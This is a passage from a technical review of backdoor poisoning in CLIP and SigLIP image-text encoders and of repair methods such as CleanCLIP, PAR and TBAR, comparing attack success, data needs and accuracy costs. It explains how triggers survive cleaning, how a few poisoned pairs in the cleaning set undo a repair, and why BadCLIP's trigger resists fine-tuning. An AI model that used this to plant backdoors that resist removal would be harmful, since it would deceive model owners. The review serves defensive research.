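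$$

Here z_jk is 1 if image j and caption k belong together and −1 otherwise, and a and b are learned during training. CLIP's loss trains the model to pick which of the N captions best fits an image, while SigLIP's trains it to judge separately whether each caption fits. Both losses treat a poisoned pair as a real one, so an attacker can plant a backdoor in either model the same way.

Singh and colleagues poisoned a released SigLIP model (ViT-B/16) by fine-tuning it, as they had done with CLIP, using two of the structured triggers that CleanCLIP handles badly. The table gives percentages. COCO accuracy is the share of images with a correct caption among the five best matches.

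| Trigger | Model | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ASR | COCO accuracy | COCO ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlay | Poisoned | 74.7 | 99.4 | 85.1 | 99.5 |
| Text overlay | After CleanCLIP | 68.4 | 87.6 | 79.9 | 90.1 |
| Text overlay | After PAR | 69.3 | 30.9 | 72.7 | 60.4 |
| Striped patch | Poisoned | 74.8 | 99.8 | 85.0 | 97.8 |
| Striped patch | After CleanCLIP | 70.2 | 56.8 | 80.4 | 61.8 |
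| Striped patch | After PAR | 70.1 | 36.6 | 74.4 | 60.1 |

PAR leaves SigLIP with a lower ASR than CleanCLIP does, but neither method removes the backdoor. Both lower ImageNet accuracy by about the same amount, but PAR lowers retrieval accuracy by 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with about five for CleanCLIP. For the striped patch, PAR's retrieval ASR is less than two points below CleanCLIP's, so an owner who uses SigLIP mainly for search would gain little from choosing PAR against this trigger.

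PAR might do better with other settings. Singh and colleagues raised its distance threshold from 2.15 to 3.4 because SigLIP's loss has a different scale, but they did not tune the new value. At 3.4, the average cosine between old and new embeddings is −0.7, an angle of about 134 degrees, compared with the 94 degrees required for CLIP. This much bigger change may be one reason why retrieval suffers.

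After CleanCLIP, the ASR for the text overlay was higher on SigLIP than on the CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 encoder (87.6% compared with 62.9%), but the ASR for the striped patch was lower (56.8% compared with 86.8%). These results do not show that SigLIP's loss makes backdoors harder to remove, because they differ by trigger and the two models also have different encoders and training data. The experiment also does not test the effect that Verma and colleagues found, because SigLIP has no single-modality loss.

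### Other repairs for combined-loss models

The difficulties Verma and colleagues describe concern CleanCLIP and its variants. PAR, InverTune and TBAR work differently and do not use the single-modality loss, so they may not have the same weakness. However, the main tests of all three used OpenAI's released CLIP, whose original training used only the image-text loss.

*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) tests a repair method called TSC on CLIP encoders and on encoders trained with SimCLR, a contrastive loss for images alone. It tests the two separately, so the results do not cover a backdoor that a model learned under both kinds of loss at once.

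### Whether to pretrain with the image-text loss alone

Verma and colleagues advise people who train on web data to use only the image-text loss, so that they can clean the model later. They accept that this may lower accuracy somewhat. Their advice is supported by all five comparisons, in which models trained this way were easier to clean.

How much accuracy an owner should give up for this depends on how large the difference is. The following table assumes that the combined loss gives a more accurate model and that repair removes the same share of its accuracy as in the experiments. It shows how much more accurate, in relative terms, that model would have to be than the image-text model before repair for the two to be equally accurate after repair.

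| Comparison | Advantage needed |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 6 million pairs, 20 passes | 84% |
| The same, with 100 passes for the combined-loss model | about 33% |
| Released ResNet-50 | about 24% |
| Vision Transformer | about 19% |

For the released ResNet-50, for example, the image-text version keeps 83% of its accuracy and the combined-loss version keeps 67%, a ratio of about 1.24. Most of these advantages are larger than the gain an added loss is likely to provide. The image-text loss is therefore the better choice if the model has a backdoor and the owner relies on CleanCLIP.

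The case for pretraining with only the image-text loss is weaker if the owner doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor. Leaving out the single-modality loss gives up its benefit in every model, in exchange for easier cleaning that helps only if the model is poisoned. Cleaning can also greatly reduce accuracy even with the image-text loss alone. The Vision Transformer lost 30% of its accuracy and the released ResNet-50 lost 17%. CleanCLIP also leaves many structured triggers working in these models.

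The advice also doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model, because the developer has already chosen the loss. That person can still find out which losses the developer used. If these included a single-modality loss, CleanCLIP's success on a model trained with only the image-text loss is weak evidence that it will work on the downloaded one, and a method that does not depend on a single-modality loss is worth trying as well.

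## How much clean data is needed, and from where

The owner of a poisoned model needs clean data to repair it, whatever loss the developer used. Published repairs use from 64 examples to 500,000 image-caption pairs, and few teams have tested whether less would be enough. The source of the data also affects the result, and a few poisoned pairs in the cleaning set can undo much of the repair.

### The number of image-caption pairs

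Bansal and colleagues ran CleanCLIP on their small models with cleaning sets of three sizes, all from CC3M. The table gives the ASR after repair, in percent.

| Trigger | 10,000 pairs | 50,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch (BadNet) | 53.0 | 50.3 | 10.5 |
| Label-consistent patch | 27.5 | 20.3 | 11.1 |
| Noise overlay (Blended) | 5.9 | 1.7 | 7.2 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

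Accuracy stayed at 18% to 19% throughout. Fine-tuning on 10,000 pairs removed the warping backdoor and brought the noise overlay almost down to the 5% mark, but the noise patch still worked on half of all images with 50,000 pairs. The overlay's rise from 1.7% to 7.2% is probably chance variation between runs, since more clean data should not strengthen a backdoor. The noise patch's 40-point drop is too large to be explained by chance.

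Bansal and colleagues conclude that backdoors triggered by visible patches are harder to remove than those with triggers spread over the whole image, but they don't explain why. One possibility is that warping and overlays change the fine texture of the entire picture, which the encoder processes with the same features it uses for ordinary photographs. Almost any retraining shifts those features. A noise patch may depend on features that ordinary photographs rarely activate, so fine-tuning on clean images would change them little.

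PAR shows a similar difference. Singh and colleagues varied the size of PAR's cleaning set on two backdoored versions of the released ResNet-50, one triggered by a patch of coloured stripes and the other by a faint overlay of stripes. Both models were 57.6% accurate before repair.

| Clean pairs | Striped patch, accuracy | Striped patch, ASR | Striped overlay, accuracy | Striped overlay, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
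| 50,000 | 48.4% | 76.8% | 48.4% | 13.4% |
| 100,000 | 48.8% | 56.0% | 48.1% | 0.5% |
| 250,000 | 53.0% | 42.4% | 53.5% | 0.1% |

Fine-tuning on 100,000 pairs is enough to remove the overlay trigger, but even 250,000 pairs are not enough for the patch. Singh and colleagues call PAR effective against the patch with 100,000 pairs. That description is generous, since the attack success rate was 56.0%, although it was lower in caption retrieval, at 22.0%. The patch is also far more vivid than the overlay, so the comparison doesn't show whether the patch is harder to remove because it is small or because it is vivid.

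PAR also loses about five points of accuracy with a smaller cleaning set, whereas CleanCLIP's accuracy hardly changed. PAR has to rebuild the match between images and captions from the cleaning set, so it probably needs more pairs. The small models that Bansal and colleagues repaired also started with much lower accuracy, so they had less to lose.

Neither experiment separates the effect of having more distinct pairs from the effect of training for longer. Both methods make ten passes over the data by default, so CleanCLIP takes about 1,560 steps with 10,000 pairs and 15,600 with 100,000. Extra passes over the same data helped CleanCLIP against the striped patch, but they also lowered accuracy. An owner with only 10,000 pairs could therefore try more passes before looking for more data. The model may start to memorise so small a set, but neither team tested whether it does.

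### The number of labelled images

Supervised fine-tuning, which turns the image encoder into an ordinary classifier, needs less data to remove the backdoor. Bansal and colleagues tried it with 5, 10 and 50 labelled ImageNet photographs per class and averaged the results over the same four attacks.

| Labelled images | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 12.7% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 21.9% | 0% |
| 50,000 | 41.0% | under 0.1% |

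Here the amount of clean data determines the accuracy but has almost no effect on the attack success rate. The reverse is true of CleanCLIP on the same models. With 5,000 images, the classifier's accuracy is below the poisoned model's zero-shot accuracy (about 19%). With 10,000, it is slightly above.

The smallest run completely removed the noise-patch backdoor in fewer than 800 steps, about half as many as CleanCLIP took with 10,000 pairs. Its learning rate was ten times CleanCLIP's, and the model did not have to preserve its match with captions. CleanCLIP may need much of its data because it has to preserve that match while removing the backdoor.

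### What each method uses

The table lists the data that each method used in its main experiments. These amounts are not minimums.

| Method | Data | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| CleanerCLIP | 500,000 pairs | None |
| PAR | 250,000 pairs | None |
| CleanCLIP | 100,000 pairs for small models, 250,000 for released CLIP | None |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50,000 labelled images | A fixed list of classes |
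| InverTune | 50,000 images, 64 of them for the final tuning | A list of labels that includes the target or a close relative |
| GARD | 20,000 ImageNet samples | None |
| Image prompts | 16 labelled images per class (16,000 for ImageNet) | A Vision Transformer |
| TBAR | 1,500 triggered pairs and 5,000 labelled images | The trigger or a good reconstruction |
| OrthoPurify | 64 examples | Clean original weights |

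Most methods that need little data rely on other information. InverTune can tune on 64 images because it has already reconstructed a trigger, and OrthoPurify can compare the suspect weights with clean ones. Image prompts need neither a reconstructed trigger nor clean weights, but they leave the backdoor in the encoder. GARD is the most promising exception because it repairs the encoder using adversarial examples it generates from 20,000 samples.

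Abdelraheem and colleagues write that TBAR, which subtracts a trigger vector from the weights, uses two orders of magnitude less data than fine-tuning on clean pairs. They compare 1,500 pairs with 100,000, a factor of 67, but don't count the 5,000 labelled images that TBAR uses to choose how much to subtract. Including those images lowers the factor to about 15.

The two kinds of data are also not interchangeable, because the 1,500 pairs must contain the trigger. Abdelraheem and colleagues saw no clear improvement from using more triggered pairs, and mixing in clean examples worsened the trade-off between accuracy and ASR. Clean examples probably make the estimate less accurate, because the weight change then includes ordinary learning as well as the backdoor.

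### Pairs from a different source

Someone who downloads a model usually can't take the cleaning set from its original training data. Bansal and colleagues also repaired their small models with 100,000 pairs from COCO or from SBU Captions, another collection of captioned photographs. Each cell gives accuracy, then ASR, in percent.

| Trigger | CC3M (original source) | COCO | SBU Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
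| Noise patch | 18.1 / 10.5 | 15.0 / 29.3 | 15.1 / 2.5 |
| Noise overlay | 18.1 / 7.2 | 14.9 / 0 | 15.0 / 19.7 |
| Warping | 18.7 / 0.1 | 15.4 / 3.8 | 15.3 / 5.4 |
| Label-consistent patch | 19.0 / 11.1 | 15.0 / 6.0 | 15.1 / 0.04 |
| Average | 18.5 / 7.2 | 15.1 / 9.8 | 15.1 / 6.9 |

Before repair, the models have an average ASR of 95.5% and an average accuracy of 18.9%. Fine-tuning on clean data from the new sources lowers ASR about as much as using the original source, but the models lose about a fifth of their accuracy.

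Bansal and colleagues attribute this drop in accuracy to differences between the datasets, but they also changed the settings. They raised the learning rate from the usual 0.00001 to 0.0005, the peak rate of the original training, and the weight of the single-modality loss from 1 to 8. In tests by Singh and colleagues, a higher learning rate lowered accuracy even though the data stayed the same. Running CleanCLIP on CC3M with the new settings would show how much of the drop comes from the data source, but Bansal and colleagues do not report such a run. They describe these settings as the best they found, so lower values presumably removed less of the backdoor or reduced accuracy more.

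The averages also don't show that the trigger most likely to survive depends on the dataset. The noise patch survives best with COCO, which removes the overlay, while the overlay survives with SBU Captions, which nearly removes the patch. Patches are therefore not always harder to remove. An owner who doesn't know the trigger has no basis for preferring one of these datasets. A mixture might be safer than either, but Bansal and colleagues did not test one.

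### Synthetic pairs

Singh and colleagues also ran PAR on SynthCLIP, a dataset of captions paired with images from a text-to-image model. They argue that real image-caption pairs are hard to verify because someone has to find the poisoned ones or label the data. The table shows results for the striped patch on a ViT-B/32, including runs on real pairs with a higher distance threshold, which forces the model further from its poisoned state.

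| Cleaning data | Threshold | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ASR | COCO accuracy | COCO ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 real pairs | 2.15 | 54.4% | 50.1% | 69.5% | 53.5% |
| 250,000 real pairs | 2.25 | 53.4% | 44.2% | 68.6% | 48.8% |
| 250,000 real pairs | 2.3 | 52.3% | 40.6% | 65.0% | 42.3% |
| 250,000 synthetic pairs | 2.15 | 50.0% | 15.9% | 71.0% | 22.6% |
| 500,000 synthetic pairs | 2.15 | 48.0% | 3.7% | 69.4% | 8.8% |

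At the same threshold, synthetic pairs leave a much lower ASR than real pairs, but ImageNet accuracy is also 4.4 points lower. Synthetic data may remove the backdoor better, or it may just change the model more, which tends to lower both ASR and accuracy.

The runs with higher thresholds help distinguish these explanations. With real pairs, each point of ImageNet accuracy lost lowers the ASR by about 4.5 points. If that trend continued down to 50.0% accuracy, the ASR would be about 30%, still almost twice the 15.9% with synthetic pairs. This extrapolation goes well beyond the tested range, so it is only weak evidence for synthetic data.

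The retrieval results are stronger evidence. Raising the threshold with real pairs lowers COCO accuracy along with the ASR, but 250,000 synthetic pairs give higher accuracy and less than half the ASR. General damage to the model can't explain that lower ASR. Similarly, for the text overlay, retrieval ASR was 45.4% with real pairs and 15.1% with synthetic ones, while COCO accuracy was 70.2% with both. Singh and colleagues suggest that SynthCLIP's captions may be better than CC3M's. More precise captions could help the model relearn what is in a picture, including one with a trigger.

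On the ResNet-50, however, synthetic pairs seem to be no better at removing the backdoor. Singh and colleagues varied the threshold with both kinds of data and found similar trade-offs between accuracy and ASR, with slightly lower accuracy for synthetic pairs. Either kind could remove the striped-patch backdoor completely if the threshold was high enough.

Measuring how far the embeddings of the same real photographs move in each repair would answer the question more directly. PAR applies its threshold to the training images, so two runs with the same threshold may move the embeddings of real photographs by different amounts. Doubling the synthetic set also doubles the number of training steps, so part of the drop from 15.9% to 3.7% may come from longer training. There is no run with 500,000 real pairs for comparison.

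Synthetic pairs are a serious option for an owner without trusted real data, especially if the model is mainly for search. Fine-tuning on them substantially lowers image classification accuracy, and the detailed evidence covers only PAR and two structured triggers.

### Poisoned pairs in the cleaning set

The experiments so far assume that the cleaning set contains no poison. Verma and colleagues tested what happens to CleanCLIP when it contains a little. They added 5 or 10 pairs with the model's own noise-patch trigger to 100,000 clean ones. With 5 poisoned pairs, the results were:

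| Pretraining loss | Pretraining data | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Image-text | 3 or 6 million pairs | Original accuracy kept, but ASR of about 30% to 50% |
| Combined | 6 million pairs | ASR of 5% or less, but about 80% of accuracy lost |
| Combined | 3 million pairs | No version with an ASR below 90% |

With a clean set, the image-text models had lost no accuracy, and the combined-loss model trained on 6 million pairs had lost 45%.

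The last row probably overstates the effect. For the models trained on 3 million pairs, the highest learning rate tried with the contaminated set was 0.00003, compared with 0.004 for the clean set. A higher rate might have lowered the ASR further. The search on the 6-million-pair models included high rates, so those results are more reliable.

Five poisoned pairs make up 0.005% of the cleaning set. That is a tenth of the share in the pretraining data, as Verma and colleagues point out, but twice the share that planted a working backdoor in one of Bansal and colleagues' models (75 pairs in 3 million). The five pairs also only have to maintain a backdoor, which should be easier than creating one. Over 20 passes, they can renew the link between the trigger and "banana" up to 100 times.

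PAR was less affected by leftover poison in the one test that Singh and colleagues report. They added 50 images with the striped overlay to 250,000 clean pairs (0.02%). After cleaning with this set, the ResNet-50's ASR fell from 95.6% to 10.7%, its retrieval ASR was 11.4%, and its accuracy was 50.8%. With a pure cleaning set, the ASR was 0.1% and accuracy was 53.5%.

PAR's fine-tuning data had four times the share of poison, yet PAR still left a lower ASR than CleanCLIP. But PAR was tested on a striped overlay, one of the triggers it removes most easily, while Verma and colleagues used a patch. The models and the number of passes also differed. Even with this easy trigger, the leftover poison raised PAR's ASR from near zero to above the 5% mark. Running both methods on the same contaminated set would show whether PAR tolerates poison better.

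### What "trusted" has to mean

A cleaning set doesn't need perfect captions. CleanCLIP works with CC3M, whose captions come from the web. But no pair in the set can link the model's trigger to its target. The set also has to be free of other triggers, or fine-tuning could introduce a new backdoor while removing the old one.

Researchers can easily meet the first condition because they planted the poison themselves and know which pairs to leave out, but an encoder's owner has no list of poisoned pairs. Bansal and colleagues assumed that the copy of CC3M they downloaded in January 2022 was clean apart from the poison they added.

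Taking a random sample of the pretraining data is therefore risky. If a share p of the data carries the trigger, the probability that a sample of n pairs contains none of it is

$$
(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}
$$

If 75 of 3 million pairs are poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 pairs has a 78% chance of containing no poison. That chance falls to 8% for 100,000 pairs and 0.2% for 250,000. A larger sample provides more data for fine-tuning but is also more likely to contain poison. At the 0.05% poisoning rate more common in experiments, a sample of 100,000 would contain about 50 poisoned pairs.

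Automatic filtering helps but doesn't remove enough poisoned pairs. At the rate Bansal and colleagues measured for noise-patch pairs, their filter would reduce those 50 to about 18, still more than three times the number that spoiled CleanCLIP. It would miss almost all label-consistent pairs.

People can check a small set more thoroughly. At five seconds a pair, checking 250,000 pairs would take about 350 hours, while checking the 16,000 images for prompt tuning would take about 22 hours. Checkers should look for mismatched captions as well as odd patterns in the images, because a false caption can be noticed even when an overlay is too faint to see. Neither check would catch a faint trigger on a correctly captioned picture.

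The safest source is one the attacker could not have reached, such as photographs that an organisation took and captioned itself. Bansal and colleagues assume that model owners have data from their own application, though few will have 100,000 captioned pictures. Synthetic image-caption pairs are easier to obtain in bulk, but the owner has to trust the image generator, which may have learned from poisoned web data.

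The CleanCLIP results favour a small set that people have checked over a large one that nobody has. With 10,000 clean pairs, CleanCLIP nearly removed the noise-overlay backdoor and completely removed the warping backdoor. It left the noise-patch backdoor with an ASR of 53%, about as bad as the 30% to 50% that Verma and colleagues found at best with 100,000 pairs, five of them poisoned.

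## What removal costs in accuracy, and when to stop

Even with a clean dataset, the owner has to decide how harsh the repair should be. CleanCLIP becomes harsher with a higher learning rate, PAR with a higher distance threshold, and TBAR with a larger subtraction. Harsher settings usually remove more of the backdoor but also reduce accuracy more, and the owner can measure only the accuracy.

### Accuracy against attack success

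Researchers often plot this trade-off with ASR on the horizontal axis and clean accuracy on the vertical. An unrepaired model appears at the top right, accurate but backdoored, and an ideal repair would move it straight left. Verma and colleagues plot a point after every pass over the cleaning set, for every learning rate they tried.

One setting beats another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and ASR and better on one of them. For example, on a ResNet-50 with the striped patch, one CleanCLIP run ended at 49.7% accuracy and 33.0% ASR, and another beat it with 49.8% and 16.8%. PAR ended at 53.0% and 42.4%. It kept 3.2 points more accuracy than the second CleanCLIP run but left a much higher ASR, so neither beats the other. The settings that no other setting beats form the Pareto frontier, and a fair comparison of two methods compares their frontiers.

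A plot can still be unfair if it varies the wrong setting. Singh and colleagues compare PAR at many thresholds with CleanCLIP at many weights of its single-modality loss. For the striped patch, CleanCLIP's learning rate matters much more than this weight, but their plot doesn't vary it.

A single pair of numbers can also be the best of many attempts. Verma and colleagues tried 69 learning rates, for 20 passes each, to clean the released CLIP model poisoned with the image-text loss. They reported the best result from the 1,380 candidate models this produced.

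Averages can also hide failures. Abdelraheem and colleagues used TBAR to remove the noise patch from CLIP classifiers trained on SUN397. Over four runs, they report a mean ASR of 1.25% and a standard deviation of 2.37. Three runs at 0% and one at 5% would give roughly these figures.

### Percentage points and relative losses

The same accuracy loss can look large or small depending on how a paper reports it. The table shows three of Verma and colleagues' CleanCLIP results for the noise patch. The released models' final accuracies are calculated from the relative losses.

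| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, combined loss | 23.86% | 13.05% | 10.8 | 45% |
| Released CLIP, image-text loss | 60.30% | about 50% | about 10 | 17% |
| Released CLIP, combined loss | 59.81% | about 40% | about 20 | 33% |

The first two models lose about the same number of correct answers per hundred images, but the relative loss is more than twice as large for the small model. The small model also has the largest relative loss of all the results, although the released CLIP with the combined loss drops the most percentage points.

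Abdelraheem and colleagues report accuracy after backdoor removal as a share of the model's original accuracy. They say TBAR preserves over 90% of clean accuracy with reconstructed triggers, so a model that starts at 61% could still lose six points.

How large the loss in accuracy looks also depends on the baseline. In one TBAR experiment, CLIP labelled 59.6% of ImageNet images correctly before any fine-tuning, 67.2% after fine-tuning on partly poisoned ImageNet data, and 63.9% after repair with TBAR. The repaired model keeps 95% of the poisoned model's accuracy but loses 44% of what the fine-tuning had added. Reporting all three accuracies lets readers calculate either figure.

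### Raising PAR's threshold

Singh and colleagues tested three values of PAR's distance threshold on a ViT-B/32. Each cell gives accuracy, then ASR, in percent.

| Model | Striped patch, ImageNet | Striped patch, COCO | Triangles, ImageNet | Triangles, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 59.8 / 99.1 | 72.5 / 98.9 | 58.9 / 99.7 | 71.9 / 99.9 |
| CleanCLIP | 54.7 / 86.8 | 70.5 / 84.7 | 54.6 / 91.4 | 70.2 / 98.5 |
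| PAR, threshold 2.15 | 54.4 / 50.1 | 69.5 / 53.5 | 54.9 / 15.6 | 70.2 / 91.5 |
| PAR, threshold 2.25 | 53.4 / 44.2 | 68.6 / 48.8 | 54.4 / 14.7 | 68.3 / 94.0 |
| PAR, threshold 2.3 | 52.3 / 40.6 | 65.0 / 42.3 | 53.8 / 12.1 | 67.6 / 89.2 |

ASR falls most during the first few points of accuracy loss. At the standard threshold of 2.15, the striped-patch model has lost 5.4 points of ImageNet accuracy and its ASR has fallen by 49 points, or about nine points for each point of accuracy lost. Raising the threshold to 2.3 lowers accuracy by another 2.1 points but ASR by only 9.5. For the triangles, the reduction in ASR per point of accuracy lost drops from about 21 points to about 3.

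On this encoder, neither backdoor's ASR comes close to 5% within the range of thresholds Singh and colleagues tested, although they write that changing the threshold can reduce ASR significantly. In retrieval, the triangles still work on 89.2% of images at the highest threshold, even though COCO accuracy has fallen by a further 2.6 points.

Cleaning works better on the ResNet-50, where higher thresholds can remove the striped-patch backdoor completely, with what Singh and colleagues call a small loss of accuracy. They plot this threshold sweep but don't list the values.

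### How tuning the baseline changes the conclusion

Researchers usually report how much a new method improves on CleanCLIP, so the result also depends on how well they tuned CleanCLIP. In the clearest example, Singh and colleagues ran CleanCLIP on the poisoned ResNet-50 published by BadCLIP's creators and compared their result with the one BadCLIP reported.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
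| None | 58.6% | 98.8% |
| CleanCLIP, settings of BadCLIP's creators | 54.0% | 89.6% |
| CleanCLIP, settings of Singh and colleagues | 53.8% | 40.1% |
| PAR | 53.4% | 30.4% |

CleanCLIP seems almost useless against BadCLIP with the first group's settings, but with the second group's settings it removes more than half of the backdoor's effect at nearly the same accuracy. PAR's lead in ASR then shrinks from 59 points to 10. The lead remains larger in COCO retrieval, where PAR leaves an ASR of 31.2% and the better-tuned CleanCLIP leaves 62.6%.

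Singh and colleagues chose these settings from five candidates, which they tested on the striped patch rather than BadCLIP, so the improvement doesn't come from fitting CleanCLIP to BadCLIP. A paper that takes its CleanCLIP settings from earlier work may overstate its own advantage over CleanCLIP.

A baseline can also lower accuracy more than necessary, as CleanCLIP probably did in Abdelraheem and colleagues' comparison with TBAR. It lowered the accuracy of their ViT-B/32 with the noise patch by 10.3 points. In Singh and colleagues' tests on the same type of model, it lowered accuracy by only 4.5 points and reached a similar ASR.

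### The cost of fine-tuning itself

A repaired model may lose accuracy because removing the backdoor damages it, or because any fine-tuning on a small, different dataset would. Repairing a model that has no backdoor can help distinguish these causes. Singh and colleagues did this with the released ResNet-50. The table compares the result with four of their poisoned models after PAR.

| Model | ImageNet before | ImageNet after | COCO before | COCO after |
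|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 59.6% | 54.3% | 72.8% | 70.0% |
| Noise patch | 57.5% | 53.3% | 73.3% | 70.5% |
| Striped patch | 57.6% | 53.0% | 73.1% | 70.2% |
| Warping | 57.7% | 54.4% | 72.5% | 71.1% |
| BadCLIP | 58.6% | 53.4% | 73.9% | 70.7% |

The clean model loses 5.3 points of ImageNet accuracy in fine-tuning, more than any of the eight poisoned ResNet-50s. The poisoned models end between 52.9% and 54.4%, at most 1.4 points below the clean one, so a backdoor adds little to the accuracy loss.

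The poisoned models lose less accuracy partly because the fine-tuning that poisoned them had already lowered ImageNet accuracy by about two points for most of them.

This comparison does not show how much of the 5.3 points comes from the new data and how much from PAR's push away from the old embeddings, because PAR pushes a clean model just as far as a poisoned one. Fine-tuning the clean model on the same pairs without the push would separate the two effects. The data probably matters a good deal, because PAR lost about five more points when Singh and colleagues used 100,000 pairs instead of 250,000.

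Repairing a model on suspicion alone lowers its accuracy by about five points, even if the model was clean. Searching for a trigger first may be worthwhile, although a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the model is clean.

### Classification and search

The never-poisoned model lost 5.3 points in ImageNet classification but only 2.8 in COCO retrieval. A likely reason is that the captioned web images used for cleaning are more like COCO's captioned photographs than ImageNet's list of 1,000 categories. COCO retrieval is also scored more leniently, since a correct caption counts anywhere among the five best matches.

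Singh and colleagues use a stricter score that counts only the best match and also covers finding an image from a caption, as a search engine does. For the ResNet-50 with the noise patch, this score fell from 33.0% to 31.6% after CleanCLIP and to 29.8% after PAR. On this encoder, PAR scored 0.3 to 1.8 points lower than CleanCLIP for all six triggers with reported results, even though the two methods had nearly equal ImageNet accuracy.

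Two methods with similar ImageNet accuracy can differ more on other tasks. On the ViT-B/32 with the striped overlay, PAR and CleanCLIP differ by only 0.4 points on ImageNet, but the share of images whose best-matching caption is correct fell from 47.4% to 39.9% after PAR and to 45.9% after CleanCLIP. Owners should therefore measure accuracy on the task they use the model for.

### When to stop

An owner who can't measure the ASR may not know when to stop training. Verma and colleagues tested whether this matters by tracking individual CleanCLIP runs on the small models they trained on 6 million pairs.

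For the model pretrained with the image-text loss alone, accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) changed smoothly during fine-tuning and settled at high accuracy and low ASR. Higher learning rates lowered the ASR further without hurting accuracy. The owner of such a model can fine-tune for as long as the budget allows and keep the final version.

Fine-tuning runs on the model pretrained with the combined loss were erratic. The best version appeared partway through, and further training could lower accuracy and raise the attack success rate again. An owner who doesn't know the trigger would notice the drop in accuracy but couldn't tell that the backdoor had returned. The reported 45% loss of accuracy is optimistic because Verma and colleagues could use the trigger to choose when to stop.

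It is unclear why the ASR rises when the cleaning data contains no triggers. One possible reason is that a poisoned model embeds triggered images close together. If the group lies near the boundary between "banana" and another class, a small change in the weights could move many images across it, and the ASR would swing widely even though the embeddings had barely changed. Tracking the average similarity between triggered images and the banana caption would test this.

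The advice to keep training may not apply to stronger models either. The smooth runs come from a model with 24% accuracy that was backdoored with a noise patch. When Singh and colleagues doubled the number of CleanCLIP passes on a released ResNet-50 backdoored with the striped patch, accuracy fell and much of the backdoor remained.

### Using a setting tuned on a known backdoor

Instead of measuring the ASR, a defender can tune the repair on a backdoor whose trigger is known and reuse the setting. Singh and colleagues do this with PAR's threshold of 2.15, which they chose on a ResNet-50 with the striped patch.

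How much of the backdoor this setting removes is hard to predict, although the loss of accuracy is predictable. Across eight triggers on the ResNet-50, accuracy after repair varied by only 1.5 points, while the ASR ranged from 0% to 42.4%. Even with the striped patch, the ASR depended on the target and the share of poisoned pairs, which an owner would not know. PAR left an ASR of 42.4% with the target "banana", 34.4% with "refrigerator", and 28.8% with "strawberry". When Singh and colleagues halved the share of poisoned pairs to 0.25%, the ASR after PAR was 19%.

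The setting also doesn't carry over to every model. For SigLIP, Singh and colleagues had to choose a different threshold.

A more cautious owner could plant a hard-to-remove trigger, such as the striped patch, in a copy of the suspect model and make the repair harsher until that trigger stops working. This would reduce accuracy more than the threshold Singh and colleagues chose. It could also fail if the attacker's backdoor is harder to remove than the planted one, for example because the model was trained on more poisoned pairs or with the combined loss.

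### Setting a limit on lost accuracy

An owner can also decide how much accuracy to give up and choose the harshest repair within that limit. Accuracy is easy to measure, but it is a poor indicator of how much of the backdoor remains. After CleanCLIP, all eight poisoned ResNet-50s had between 52.9% and 53.8% accuracy, while their attack success rates ranged from 0% for warping to 62.3% for the striped patch.

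A limit on accuracy loss can also rule out every successful repair. For the small model pretrained with the combined loss, an owner willing to lose a fifth of the accuracy would not have reached the 5% mark in any of Verma and colleagues' runs, even with 100 passes. A limit is still useful with gradient ascent, which tends to overshoot, because it prevents the worst damage.

### Measuring a reconstructed trigger

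The third substitute is the ASR of a reconstructed trigger, measured on the suspect model itself. On poisoned models, the triggers that Sun and colleagues reconstructed with InverTune worked almost as often as the real ones.

The measurement is less reliable if the repair trained the encoder against the same reconstructed trigger, because that trigger can stop working before the real one does, as happened with TBAR. If the target label was wrong, the real trigger may have barely weakened.

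Running a new search on the repaired model is a better check than retesting the old pattern, because the search can find another pattern that leads to the target. The owner can compare the search's success rate with the very low rate that the same search reaches on a clean CLIP.

Reconstructed triggers may be more useful for deciding when to stop CleanCLIP or PAR, since neither method trains on them. The owner could reconstruct a trigger before the repair, measure its ASR after every pass, and keep the most accurate version of the model on which the trigger no longer works. For models pretrained with the combined loss, this might identify the good version partway through the repair. The approach would need testing first, because the reconstructed and real triggers may not weaken at the same rate.

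If the search finds no trigger even before fine-tuning, the owner cannot track the attack success rate (ASR) and can only rely on a preset fine-tuning strength and a limit on accuracy loss.

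## Backdoors that survive cleaning or return after it

A low ASR after a repair shows only that the original trigger fails in the researchers' test. The backdoor may be dormant, so that a slightly different trigger can still activate it, or it may be gone but unusually easy to plant again. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers need to compare the repaired model with one that was never poisoned, because attackers can fool or poison that model too.

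| State of the backdoor | Original trigger | Slightly altered trigger | Training on a few poisoned pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Works | Works | Not needed |
| Dormant | Fails | Works more often than on a never-poisoned model | Not needed |
| Gone but easy to replant | Fails | Works no better than on a never-poisoned model | Needs fewer pairs than a never-poisoned model |
| Removed for good | Fails | Works no better than on a never-poisoned model | Needs as many pairs as a never-poisoned model |

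After prompt tuning, the backdoor is clearly dormant, because it works again as soon as someone uses the encoder without the prompts. When a repair changes the weights, it is harder to tell whether the backdoor is dormant or gone.

### Why BadCLIP stays active

The BadCLIP backdoor usually survives fine-tuning on clean data. Liang reasoned that fine-tuning removes backdoors because the clean pairs conflict with what the model learned from the poisoned ones, so a backdoor that causes little conflict should survive. BadCLIP therefore uses a trigger that, even before any poisoning, moves an image's embedding close to those of captions about the target, bananas, and of real banana photographs.

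Because the triggered images start out near the banana captions, poisoning needs to change the weights only slightly, which leaves little for fine-tuning to undo. The triggered images also lie close to real photographs of bananas, which makes fine-tuning less effective. The cleaning set contains such photographs with matching captions, and the image-text loss keeps the two close together. Triggered images that the encoder places among these photographs tend to stay near the captions too. Images with ordinary noise triggers lie well apart from real bananas, so the cleaning data does not help keep them near the captions.

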